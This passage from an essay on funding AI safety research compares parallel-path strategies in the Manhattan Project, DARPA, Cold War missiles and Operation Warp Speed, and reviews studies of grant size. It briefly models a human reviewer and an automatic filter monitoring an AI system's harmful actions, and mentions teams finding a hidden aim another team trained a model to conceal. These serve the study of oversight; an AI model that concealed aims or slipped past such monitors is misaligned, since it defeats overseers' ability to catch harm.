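| Everything else | 393 | 21% | Site services, raw materials, other research and overheads |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | |

The three enrichment plants took just over half the money, and Hanford another fifth. Los Alamos, which developed both bomb designs, took only 4 per cent. Funding implosion as a backup until July 1944 therefore took a very small share of the budget, yet the Hanford plutonium would have been useless for the war without it. The heavy water plants were also a cheap backup, in case graphite proved unsuitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Graphite worked, and the project made little use of the heavy water.

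Nelson's theory of parallel paths supports running several approaches while they are still cheap compared with the finished system. The project's leaders went much further and built full-size plants for several methods, because they thought they had no time to wait for results. A safety funder with limited money has better reason to fund something like the small implosion group than something like the two enrichment plants that each cost about a quarter of the project's budget.

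Spare capacity within a single approach also protected the project. DuPont, which built the Hanford reactors, had installed many extra fuel tubes, although some scientists complained that this was too cautious. When the first reactor started up in September 1944, it repeatedly shut itself down because the reaction produced xenon, a gas that absorbed too many neutrons. The extra tubes let the engineers add enough uranium to overcome the problem. A second reactor of the same design without the extra tubes would have failed in the same way.

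### Combining approaches instead of picking a winner

Nelson used the Manhattan Project as an example of choosing the best of several parallel paths. Lenfle argues that this leaves out what happened in 1944, when the project's leaders moved resources from the gun design to implosion, added a method they had rejected, and combined three enrichment methods they had treated as rivals.

Lenfle describes the project as a pure contest between methods until the crisis forced a change. Gosling's history suggests a more gradual shift. Groves had already reduced the gaseous diffusion plant's task to about 50 per cent enrichment in late summer 1943, so it could supply the electromagnetic plant. The evidence supports Lenfle's main finding, but the managers seem to have been learning to combine methods for at least a year.

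This changes how a funder should value an approach. In the standard model, a parallel path is useful only if it might turn out to be the best. Thermal diffusion was never going to be the best method, but it improved the output of the method that did the final enrichment.

Something similar can happen in AI safety. Suppose an AI system takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. An expert reviewer catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions she checks but has time to check only 100 actions a day. If she picks them at random, she catches about one harmful action a day. An automatic filter flags 100 actions, including 8 of the harmful ones. The filter would be a poor safeguard alone, since 92 of its 100 warnings are false. But if the reviewer checks only the flagged actions, she catches between seven and eight harmful ones a day. A funder who made the two methods compete and dropped the loser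 would miss most of this benefit.

Engineers could link the enrichment plants without redesigning them because each plant took in uranium and sent out uranium with a higher share of uranium-235. Two safety methods cannot be combined this way if they require training the same model in incompatible ways. A funder can make it more likely that methods will work together by asking grantees to publish their tools in forms that other teams can use.

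Lenfle also thinks managing approaches in this way requires strong central leadership with a view of the whole project. Oppenheimer could reassign scientists in days, which a foundation cannot do with independent grantees. This is an argument for one large research programme over many small grants. But the project's secrecy increased the need for central leadership. Hershberg notes that for a time Conant was the only scientist able to assess results from all the research centres. In a field that publishes its results, anyone who reads them can notice that two methods could be combined.

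The history of thermal diffusion also supports having more than one funder. The bomb project had rejected the method, and it was available in 1944 only because the Navy had kept paying for it. If one grantmaker controls nearly all the money in a field, an approach it wrongly rejects may have no other source of funding.

### What one success can prove

Economists and historians study the Manhattan Project because it succeeded. Lenfle chose it as the best-known example of parallel paths, but a single case chosen because it is well known cannot show how often the strategy works. It is also impossible to know what the project would have achieved by spending everything on one path. The uranium and plutonium paths had each produced a bomb by early August 1945, so either might have been enough if the goal had been a single bomb by then. But the military expected to need several. In August 1944 Groves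 forecast a uranium bomb by August 1945 and only one or two more by the end of that year, so the plutonium path also offered a larger supply.

The project's leaders also had an unusually clear test of success. The explosion in New Mexico, equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT, proved that implosion worked. AI safety researchers have no comparable test, so they might combine several methods as skilfully as Groves did and still not know whether the result was safe.

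Money hardly constrained the project, which was spending $100 million a month by mid-1944. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the total cost at about $30 billion in 2012 prices, more than thirty times what the donor with $1 billion could give. Lenfle denies that these wartime conditions limit his findings, since ample money gave managers more freedom to try different strategies. This is a fair defence of combining and adding approaches, which can save money, but a much less convincing defence of building everything at once.

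The urgency that justified the cost rested largely on a mistaken fear of a German bomb. Gosling writes that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, and that Allied fears persisted until an intelligence mission in 1944. Wellerstein explains that German scientists understood much of the physics, but their programme never came close to industrial production. Conant had written that there would be much less need for haste if the bomb was unlikely to decide the war. With accurate intelligence, he might have funded fewer methods or tried some of them one after another.

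Haste also led the project to take more risks. Arthur Compton, who led the reactor research, built the first reactor under the stands of a football stadium in Chicago without telling Groves or the executive committee. When Conant found out, he reportedly turned white but thought it was too late to stop the experiment. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that the project accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere in its first bomb test. The project had no domestic competitor, but fear of a foreign one was enough to make it race. The paper advises any government-led AGI project to spend heavily on finding out how far its rivals have actually got. Safety funders may therefore achieve more by paying for accurate public estimates of developers' progress than by paying to speed up a favoured developer's research.

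### A Manhattan Project for AI

Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, objects to calls for a new Manhattan Project whenever a problem seems important. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, he points out that about 80 per cent of the money went on the sites that made bomb material, so the project was more an industrial effort than a scientific one. It also cost five times Vannevar Bush's early estimate of $400 million, and secrecy hid the overrun from nearly all of Congress.

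Wellerstein's more serious objection is that the project's purpose changed with almost no outside debate. It began as a defence against a German bomb and ended with attacks on Japan, which had no bomb. Fewer than a dozen people considered wartime policy, and those in power never took seriously the concerns of a group of Chicago scientists. The secrecy did not even keep out Soviet spies. He thinks a new Manhattan Project would make sense only against a threat as grave as a Nazi atomic bomb seemed to be. Some safety funders believe advanced AI is such a threat, but his warning about accountability would still apply to them.

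People who call for an AI version of the Manhattan Project mean very different things by it. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, mention a former manager at the Pentagon's research agency who thought that creating AGI would probably require one. In 2025 the US Department of Energy called for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* replied that the original was a warning about putting science at the service of state power. Later that year, President Trump claimed the same urgency and ambition as the wartime project in his order creating the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI. A 2025 commentary in the South China Morning Post called the comparison misleading because Silicon Valley is organised so differently from wartime Los Alamos. The Energy Department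 and the order used the comparison mainly to convey urgency and national effort, so it doesn't settle how many organisations or approaches there should be.

Other writers do mean one organisation, or at least fewer organisations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a possible "US National Project" that could concentrate AI development among fewer developers, which might make it easier to slow or stop. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* assumes a single government-led effort. By contrast, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the phrase "AI Manhattan Projects" for the efforts of several rival companies.

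A government that copied the wartime structure for AI would start from a different position. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology, and that software is harder to contain than physical material. It also cites a warning, based on the project's security breaches, against delaying AI safety work because secrecy is expected to preserve a lead.

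None of these uses of the phrase requires a bet on one technical approach. A single AI project could fund several competing safety methods or only one. The Manhattan Project is a precedent only for the first option, since Groves funded several competing methods of enrichment.

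## DARPA, missile and vaccine programmes

After the war, American defence agencies kept paying rival teams to pursue a single goal, though seldom with as much money as Groves had. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) did this routinely. The government set it up in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to fund military research that the armed services might think too speculative.

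### How DARPA runs a programme

DARPA has no laboratories. About a hundred programme managers decide how to spend its money. Most are scientists and engineers who come from universities, companies or the military and stay for three to five years. A manager proposes a goal that seems just out of reach. If the director approves it, the manager invites proposals and funds several teams with different approaches. Each team's contract sets milestones, which are results it must show by a certain date. At the end of each phase, the manager continues funding only the teams with the best results, a practice called down-selection.

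George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s, expected every proposal to answer a short list of questions. One was what mid-term and final "exams" would show whether the work had succeeded. A manager who can't describe these exams in advance will later have to choose between teams on reputation or instinct.

DARPA's High Productivity Computing Systems programme began with five companies, then gave more money to fewer of them at each stage. The agency wanted supercomputers that were much faster and much easier to program. In 2002 it paid Cray, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Silicon Graphics and Sun Microsystems about $3 million each for a year of design studies. In 2003 it kept Cray, IBM and Sun and gave each about $50 million for three more years of research. In 2006 it dropped Sun and awarded Cray $250 million and IBM $244 million to build prototypes.

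DARPA's awards total about $660 million, of which about $59 million, or 9 per cent, went to the three companies it dropped. Finding out which designs to drop therefore cost little compared with building the others. Both finalists produced working machines. Cray turned its design into a successful commercial line in 2012. IBM's machine sold in small numbers, and in 2011 IBM withdrew from its biggest order, at the University of Illinois, because of the cost. If DARPA had kept only IBM in 2006, it would have saved $250 million but lost the more successful computer.

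Sun's work was not wasted either. The company published the code of the programming language it had designed for the programme, and researchers kept developing it for years. Lenfle passes on similar advice from the management scholar Christoph Loch, who thinks managers should deliberately use what rejected teams have learned.

### Stopping projects at ARPA-E

The best data on how such managers behave come from ARPA-E, the energy department's version of DARPA. By March 2026 it had given $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects, according to the association of American research universities, whose members receive some of the money (AAU, 2026). That is about $2.5 million per project. ARPA-E's managers can quickly end a project that fails to progress (*ARPA-E can’t reach the promised land alone*, Physics Today).

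Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used the agency's internal records to study how managers exercise this power. They found that managers often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor results than to good ones. Projects that lost time or money later produced fewer short-term outputs than uncut projects of similar final size. This suggests that managers mostly cut the right projects, though losing time might itself have reduced their output.

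The ARPA-E managers seem to have been slower to react to good news than to bad. This matters for a safety funder who hopes for rare, very large successes. Stopping failures limits losses, but the funder also has to notice successes early and give them much more money.

ARPA-E managers were bolder in choosing projects. In separate research, Goldstein and Kearney found that they tended to fund proposals that outside experts disagreed about, and that this did not significantly reduce short-term performance. A committee that averages its members' scores would usually reject such proposals in favour of ones that every member rated fairly well. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) also considered the managers' independence important, but cautioned that it is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for success.

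Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019) that this way of funding suits research with a practical mission, on technologies still in the slow early stage before rapid improvement, in fields where good ideas have trouble finding support. AI safety has a practical mission, and many of its methods are young. The last condition holds for some approaches more than others. A developer will pay for a method that makes its product more reliable, but may have little interest in one that only shows when the product should not be released.

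*A New Model for Philanthropy?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that other governments and departments have found the model hard to copy. Hiring programme managers is much easier than leaving them alone once they start ending projects that have powerful supporters.

### Atlas and Titan

The missile programme of the 1950s was much larger and more urgent. According to Watson's *The Origin of the APL Strategic Systems Department*, President Eisenhower limited it to one main design and one backup in each of two classes. Atlas and Titan were to be intercontinental missiles, and Thor and Jupiter were to have a range of about 1,500 nautical miles.

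Atlas saved weight with a skin of paper-thin stainless steel, which needed gas pressure to keep its shape. Sceptics feared that it would crumple when the engines fired, according to the National Park Service's *First Generation ICBMs*. In October 1955 the Air Force therefore hired another company to build Titan, which had a conventional airframe. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the programme, also used separate contractors for the guidance, engines, nose cone and airframe of each missile, in case any of them failed. Acquisition Talk's *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency* (2020) quotes an Air Force historian who traces this practice to the Manhattan Project.

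Air Force/Space Digest (1964) reported that Titan's supporters had thought competition might also motivate the airframe makers, while critics had complained that Titan duplicated Atlas. In 1956 the Air Force secretary, Donald Quarles, proposed dropping one of the two missiles as redundant.

The Atlas airframe held, so the Air Force never needed Titan for its original purpose. Titan was still reasonable insurance, but it protected against only one kind of failure. Atlas and the first Titan both used liquid oxygen, which crews had to load just before launch, so both were slow to fire and hard to keep ready. The Air Force retired them in 1965, when it had enough solid-fuelled Minuteman missiles to replace them. Thor and Jupiter used liquid fuel too, so all four of Eisenhower's missiles had the same weakness. A safety funder who pays for a second approach because of one worry about the first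 should also check whether the two share other weaknesses.

*Bernard A. Schriever* (Neufeld, 2005) reports that Schriever had agreed to run the programme only if he received sweeping authority, and that he could bypass much of the Air Force's bureaucracy. Its other long-range missiles did badly. The Air Force spent ten years on the winged Navaho but never put it into service, although the missile's engines later powered other missiles and space launchers. Snark, another winged missile, became operational in February 1961, and the government declared it obsolete by June.

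Ballistic missiles gained favour over winged ones partly because of developments outside the missile programmes. In 1952 an advisory committee recommended a schedule under which no intercontinental missile would be operational until 1965. Physicists then predicted that hydrogen warheads would soon be light enough for a smaller rocket and powerful enough to make great accuracy unnecessary. By February 1954 another committee thought a missile could be ready by 1960. A contest between existing designs would not have revealed this. A funder who reviews grants only against the milestones she wrote two years ago could miss a similar change, such as a new kind of AI model that makes a neglected method practical.

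### Polaris

The Navy's submarine missile, Polaris, is the usual example of the opposite strategy. In *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil argue that the managers of the atomic bomb programme explored several solutions at once because they could not foresee what would go wrong, whereas the managers of Polaris concentrated on controlling the design process.

Polaris nevertheless began as an alternative to Jupiter, an Army missile project that the Navy joined in 1955. Jupiter was very large, and its liquid oxygen was dangerous and would boil away in a submerged submarine, so Admiral William Raborn's office also studied solid fuel. Watson reports that the office's first solid-fuel concept weighed 162,000 pounds and was impractical. In the summer of 1956 a study group learned that nuclear warheads would soon become much smaller, which made a missile of about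 28,000 pounds possible. That December the Navy left Jupiter and put its effort into Polaris.

Raborn could concentrate on one design partly because the Army and Air Force would still have had four other missiles in development if Polaris had failed. The Navy had also compared the options before committing, and it chose once new evidence clearly favoured one.

Accounts differ on how technically difficult Polaris was. Watson, whose laboratory worked on it, lists major advances in navigation, guidance and materials, and entirely new technology for launching under water. Pryce (2011), in *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List*, summarises the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky's history of the project, which found that Polaris arrived on time and on budget partly because its managers did not seek a fundamental advance. Both accounts can be right about different parts of the work.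 The Navy wanted a range of 1,500 nautical miles but sent the first version to sea in 1960 with about 1,200, and improved it later.

Polaris also made famous the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), a planning method that charts every task in a project and shows which ones would delay the rest. Laufer (2014) quotes research which found that engineers did not use PERT to build the missile, and Sapolsky's judgement that its main value was in impressing people. Auditors and budget officials left the programme alone because they believed it had an advanced management system. According to the Atlantic Council, Sapolsky gave more weight to fear of the Soviet Union and to competition with the other services' missiles.

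In the 1960s the Defense Department made tight, phased control its standard for large projects. Lenfle and Loch argue in *Lost Roots* that managers then forgot how much earlier projects had relied on parallel trials and trial and error. Phased control works when managers already know roughly what they are building, but few people can say they know this about a method for making highly capable AI safe. A foundation that asks its grantees for elaborate plans and quarterly charts may be copying the least useful part of Polaris.

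### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the American government announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to deliver 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021. Officials planned to narrow a field of more than 100 candidates to 14 and then to about seven. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief scientific adviser, wanted two candidates from each of four technologies, so that one technology's failure would not end the programme.

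The government eventually signed large contracts for six vaccines using three technologies. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines give the body's cells instructions for making a protein from the virus. Viral-vector vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the protein itself.

| Vaccine | Technology | Federal contracts by August 2020 ($ billion) | Result |
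|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | 1.95 | US authorisation in December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 2.5 | US authorisation in December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | 1.5 | US authorisation in February 2021, with tight limits from May 2022 |
| Oxford–AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 1.2 | Wide use abroad but no US authorisation |
| Novavax | Protein | 1.6 | US authorisation in July 2022 |
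| Sanofi–GSK | Protein | 2.1 | European approval of a later version in November 2022, but no US authorisation |

These contracts add up to almost $11 billion, and later orders took the total much higher. Most of them paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Schriever had likewise started producing missiles before his engineers had finished the design. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, objected that production should wait for thorough tests. The case for haste was stronger with vaccines, because each month of delay meant more deaths, while the worst likely result of starting early was a warehouse full of useless doses.

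The first two vaccines arrived within eight months of the announcement, far faster than past vaccines. The programme still missed its target, since companies had released only about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021.

The results also show that candidates using the same technology can fail together. Both mRNA vaccines worked very well, although regulators had never approved an mRNA vaccine before. Both viral-vector vaccines caused a rare but dangerous clotting disorder, which led American regulators to restrict one of them. Both protein vaccines came late, though for different reasons. Merck tried two vaccines based on the fourth technology, live viruses that can multiply in the body, and abandoned both in January 2021 because they produced weak immune responses.

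DARPA's early funding had helped to make mRNA vaccines, the winning technology, an option for the government. About a decade earlier, one of the agency's managers, Dan Wattendorf, had started a programme on them. In 2013 DARPA awarded Moderna up to $25 million, about one per cent of the billions that Moderna received from Operation Warp Speed by August 2020.

### How many vaccines were worth backing

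Susan Athey, Michael Kremer and other economists advised governments in 2020 on how many vaccine candidates to support. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) describes their method. In their model, a candidate can fail for reasons specific to it, because its whole technology fails, or because no vaccine against the virus is possible. They added candidates to the portfolio as long as the expected benefit of one more exceeded its cost.

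A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a vaccine is possible at all. If it is, each technology has a 60 per cent chance of working, and each candidate that uses a working technology has a 50 per cent chance. With k candidates on each of m technologies, the chance of at least one success is

0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ᵏ))ᵐ].

Six vaccine candidates that all use one technology have a 53 per cent chance of producing a vaccine. Doubling the number of candidates to twelve raises that chance by less than one percentage point, because the main remaining risk is that the technology fails. Six candidates spread over three technologies have a 75 per cent chance, and twelve have an 82 per cent chance. Adding two candidates that use a fourth technology to the six spread over three would also give an 82 per cent chance.

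The best number of candidates depends on how much success is worth. Suppose each candidate costs $2 billion and there are only three technologies. If an early vaccine is worth $500 billion, the government should back twelve candidates, since the twelfth adds about $3.2 billion of expected benefit and a thirteenth would add only $1.6 billion. If a vaccine is worth $20 billion, it should back three, one on each technology. This may explain why economists have given such different advice. According to Lenfle, RAND's researchers concluded in the 1950s that the benefit of further parallel attempts fell quickly after three or four. The vaccine economists valued success in trillions of dollars and wanted governments to spend far more than they did.

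Safety funders could use the same method by grouping grants that share an assumption. Their probability estimates would be much less reliable, because vaccine researchers could estimate how often candidates fail from records of hundreds of earlier trials, but nobody has yet seen any safety method succeed or fail on a system much more capable than people.

The government also narrowed the field less than DARPA would have. It bought doses of all six vaccines before the main trial results, then relied mostly on those results and regulators' decisions to select among them. That made sense when saving a few months mattered more than saving several billion dollars.

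### Programmes that spread their bets and failed

Polaris and the COVID-19 vaccines, like the atomic bomb, are famous because they succeeded, so they are a biased sample. By comparison, researchers have taken several different kinds of HIV vaccine into large trials since the late 1990s. Only one, in Thailand, seemed to give any protection, of about 31 per cent, and a trial of a modified version in South Africa found none. The virus mutates quickly and hides inside the body's own cells, and parallel attempts have not yet overcome these obstacles. Operation Warp Speed succeeded partly because it had an easier target.

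*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes a DARPA programme that spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 trying to produce machine intelligence. The agency spread this money across faster chips, new kinds of computer, and software for vision, speech and reasoning. It planned to combine the results in three military systems, including a vehicle that could drive itself across country. The programme did not produce machine intelligence, but it did produce some valuable technology, particularly in parallel computing.

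DARPA spread the money widely, but much of it went to parts that all had to work together, so spreading it reduced the risk of failure less than it seemed to. If a vehicle needs five new components and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being ready, the chance that all five are ready is only 33 per cent. Paying two independent teams to build each component would raise that chance to 82 per cent, at about twice the cost. DARPA did fund rival computer designs, but a better computer could not make up for vision software that confused a shadow with the edge of the road.

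A safety funder can make the same mistake. She might pay one group to detect deception in AI models, another to correct it and a third to persuade developers to use the correction. If any one of them fails, the other two may achieve little, so the three grants are less diversified than they look.

It is also hard to tell when a programme like this has failed. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a DARPA race with a $2 million prize. Some of the ideas they used came from work the agency had funded in the 1980s. A manager who judged that research after ten years would have called it a failure, but might not have after 22. A government that wants better vehicles can wait that long, but a safety programme's results would come too late if dangerous AI arrived first.

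### What a private safety funder could copy

The successful programmes had a goal that everyone involved could recognise, a manager who could stop work or move money, tests that separated good approaches from bad ones, and enough money to build the best one at full scale. Private safety funders have these to very different degrees.

AI safety funders can set goals as specific as DARPA's. A manager can't measure progress towards "make AI safe", but could ask teams to find a hidden aim in a model that another team has trained to conceal it. Public agencies have started to work this way. ARIA, a British agency modelled on DARPA, set aside £59 million in 2024 for its Safeguarded AI programme, which seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave.

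Foundations can also stop funding work, but they tend to do so by declining to renew a grant after a year or two. Many of their grants are for general support and have no milestones. DARPA can drop a team at IBM without closing IBM, but a foundation that drops a ten-person research group may end both the group and its approach. A funder that plans to down-select should tell grantees at the start and pay for a few months of work after the decision, so that researchers can publish what they have and move to another team.

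Money is less of an obstacle than the famous examples suggest. Operation Warp Speed's first contracts cost at least fourteen times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024, but DARPA's five supercomputer studies cost only $15 million in total. Several foundations could afford a first round of that size every year. The later stage of building a safeguard into a popular AI model is more expensive and also requires access to the model. A funder would therefore need a developer or a government to take over, much as DARPA relies on the armed services to buy what its programmes invent.

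The largest gap between vaccine development and AI safety is in testing. Pfizer's main trial enrolled more than 40,000 people and waited until 170 of them had caught COVID-19. Of these, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine, an efficacy of 95 per cent. Regulators could trust the result because the trial measured the disease the vaccine was meant to prevent, in the kinds of people who would receive it. AI safety researchers have no equivalent test and must use substitutes, such as flaws deliberately planted in today's models.

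If a substitute measure is misleading, down-selection can remove approaches that would have worked. Safety funders who want to use DARPA's methods should pay for better tests before running a competition. Until they have those tests, they can reasonably drop teams that fail to deliver what they promised, but they should be slower to drop a whole approach just because its rivals score higher.

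## Studies of how grant size affects science

Governments have run too few programmes like Operation Warp Speed for researchers to estimate what a typical extra dollar buys. But governments have also made hundreds of thousands of ordinary research grants, and researchers have compared the results of large and small ones. Most of these comparisons favour spreading money over more recipients. However, they count people or laboratories rather than research approaches, and nearly all measure success by papers and citations.

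### Larger grants usually buy less per dollar

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) screened more than 3,500 articles and examined 92 in detail. Only 24 of these compared the amount of funding with results, while 28 were opinion pieces or other short comments. Of the 19 studies that related grant size to performance, 17 found that larger grants did worse, made no difference, or had flat or diminishing returns above some level.

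That count combines findings of diminishing returns, where extra money still does some good, with findings that a larger grant makes no difference.

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian university researchers who received operating grants from the national science council in 2002. They assumed that a researcher's impact, I, depends on funding, F, according to

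I = aFᵇ.

If b is 1, doubling a grant doubles the impact. If b is less than 1, two half-size grants achieve more than one full-size grant, by a factor of 2 to the power (1 − b). The last column of the table shows this factor for each estimate of b, assuming an extra recipient would do as well as existing researchers with grants of that size.

| Field | Measure | Estimated b | Effect of splitting one grant into two |
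|---|---|---|---|
| Animal biology | Papers | 0.40 | 52% more |
| Animal biology | Citations | 0.76 | 18% more |
| Chemistry | Papers | 0.84 | 12% more |
| Chemistry | Citations | 1.14 | 9% fewer |
| Ecology and evolution | Papers | 0.39 | 53% more |
| Ecology and evolution | Citations | 0.73 | 21% more |

The case for splitting is much stronger for papers than for citations, because none of the three citation estimates differs statistically significantly from 1. Funding explained only 3 to 28 per cent of the variation between researchers, depending on the field and the measure.

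Researchers with equal funding varied so much that splitting a large grant between two of them gave a better chance of a major paper than giving it all to one. Fortin and Currie calculated that the best paper by one researcher with a large grant would receive 14 per cent fewer citations, on average, than the best paper from a pair of researchers with half the money each. Splitting the grant would also increase the number of highly cited papers by 20 per cent.

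American medical grants are larger. Jeremy Berg was director of the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In a post for NIGMS (2010), he compared 2,938 investigators' NIH funding in 2006 with the papers that came from it over the next three and a half years. The typical number of papers and the standing of the journals both rose with funding until about $700,000 a year. Aagaard and colleagues put the peak at about $750,000 per laboratory, with only modest gains above roughly $250,000 to $300,000.

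Berg called his analysis preliminary and advised some scepticism, partly because it left out money from other funders. NIGMS's *Funding Outcomes* gives a correlation of 0.14 between funding and papers, which means that differences in funding accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in how much people published.

According to the review, Doyle and colleagues examined 1,755 grants from the US National Institute of Mental Health and found diminishing returns above about $4.5 million. That threshold is for a whole grant, or $900,000 a year over five years, whereas Berg's, which is a sixth as large, is for a single year. Berg also counted only direct research costs, and *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* estimates that overheads add about 50 cents to each dollar of direct costs. By the standards of this research, the donor who divides $1 billion into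 two hundred grants of $5 million is still making large grants.

*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) is the broadest of these studies, covering 12,720 researchers in Quebec who shared C$8.1 billion in grants over fifteen years. Its estimates of b range from 0.08 to 0.32 across all fields and measures. In most cases, output rose quickly up to about C$50,000 a year and more slowly after that. In natural sciences and engineering, output began to fall at about C$300,000.

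These estimates depend heavily on a few unusual researchers. When Mongeon and colleagues removed 60 of the 3,142 natural scientists and engineers, the estimate for highly cited papers rose from 0.24 to 1.22, and a value above 1 implies increasing returns. Estimates for the other fields and measures also rose but stayed below 1. The general pattern of diminishing returns is therefore more reliable than any single estimate.

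### The case for large grants

Supporters of large grants argue that some research needs a critical mass of people or equipment that no small grant can fund. Bloch, Kladakis and Sørensen (2023), in *Size matters! On the implications of increasing the size of research grants*, also mention the hope that moving money to the best researchers will produce more path-breaking work. Large grants can reduce administrative work, attract good staff and let a group change direction without applying again.

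The two studies of grant size that the review counts as positive give this view limited support. Katz and Matter found that the NIH's best-funded researchers published more papers and were cited more than others. Yan and colleagues found that papers with more funding were cited more. Neither study tested for diminishing returns, and well-funded laboratories can publish more than poorly funded ones even if each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.

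Centres of excellence, which bring many researchers together under one large grant, have mixed results. Ida and Fukuzawa compared 374 Japanese research teams and found that centre funding was associated with higher output in four of eight fields. Langfeldt and colleagues followed 12 Scandinavian centres from five years before their grants to five years after. The money seemed to do little for some already distinguished groups and more for less recognised ones. A funder who wants to create a centre may therefore achieve more by choosing a promising group than the most famous one.

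Critical mass may also be smaller than its supporters suggest. Several of the studies that Aagaard and colleagues reviewed favour teams of about five to eight people. *Research groups* reports that, in most analyses of individual groups, output per member was either unrelated to group size or fell as the group grew. Very small grants can be wasteful too, and Aagaard and colleagues conclude that the best grant size lies between the extremes and varies by field and country.

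### How selection distorts the comparison

None of these studies assigned grant sizes at random, so the laboratories with large grants were different from the start. This can make large grants look better than they are. For example, if doubling any laboratory's money raises its output by 40 per cent, a funder might give double grants to laboratories that would produce 50 per cent more than others on equal money. Those laboratories would then produce 2.1 times as much as the others (1.4 × 1.5) on twice the money. Anyone comparing the totals would think returns increase, although they actually diminish.

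Selection can also make large grants look worse. Suppose doubling the money would double any laboratory's output, but the double grants go to laboratories whose experiments cost 60 per cent more per paper. Those laboratories will publish only 1.25 times as much as the others (2 ÷ 1.6), so returns will seem to diminish sharply even though they are constant. Something like this may have happened in Quebec, where Mongeon and colleagues found that most of the best-funded researchers were older and had important administrative duties. Some may have lent their names to applications while colleagues did the research.

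Incomplete funding records add to the uncertainty. If a study misses some income at random, the link between money and output will look weaker than it is, and returns will seem to diminish faster than they do. Fortin and Currie, by contrast, think that people in their data who won one grant were likely to win others, so the true differences in funding were larger than the recorded ones and returns diminished even faster than their results showed.

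Comparing the same researchers over time avoids some of these problems. Fortin and Currie found that researchers whose grants grew from one four-year period to the next did not increase their output more than others did. However, four years may be too short for extra money to show results.

The American economic stimulus of 2009 let the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 projects that had scored too low for its normal budget. Their median award was $1.03 million, compared with $1.87 million for the 458 projects that had qualified normally. Danthi and colleagues found that the two groups had a similar citation impact per million dollars. The stimulus projects were smaller and lower-ranked, so their smaller size might have made up for weaker proposals, or neither difference might have mattered. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) points out that the absence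 of a clear difference does not prove that the two groups were equally productive.

### Long, flexible funding for a chosen few

The best evidence for backing selected people generously comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity. It appoints scientists for about five years, usually renews them at least once and lets them change projects freely. It bases renewals largely on a scientist's five best papers, and gives those it doesn't renew two more years of funding while they look for other support. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funded a specific project for three to five years and was less forgiving of failure.

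*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still depended on ordinary grants. The study gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and also examined how each scientist's work changed after appointment. Its preferred estimates are that HHMI funding raised the number of papers by 39 per cent and the number of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent.

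HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, and they moved into newer topics. If HHMI had simply picked people who were about to succeed anyway, there would be little reason to expect more such papers. Azoulay and colleagues think the scientists took more risks because the institute tolerated early failure.

The comparison still depends on matching scientists by observable characteristics, and HHMI's judges, who also read each finalist's plans, may have recognised promise that publication records don't show. HHMI's scientists also had larger research budgets and more prestige, so the study cannot separate the effect of money from that of freedom. A safety funder could reasonably copy the long terms and the gradual end to funding, which cost little extra, without concluding that each recipient should get much more per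 year.

That freedom is more valuable because reviewers have a poor record of judging bold ideas. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers advised him to drop the third, a method of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it was almost certain to fail. He spent most of the grant on it anyway and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

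### Do small teams make the breakthroughs?

Funders who prefer small grants often cite evidence that small teams do more original work. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. They used a disruption index,

D = (A − B) / (A + B + C).

For any paper, A is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its sources, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only its sources. The paper's score, D, is (A − B) / (A + B + C), so if A is 100, B is 20 and C is 80, D is 0.4. A high score suggests that later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point, and a negative score suggests they treated it as a development of earlier work.

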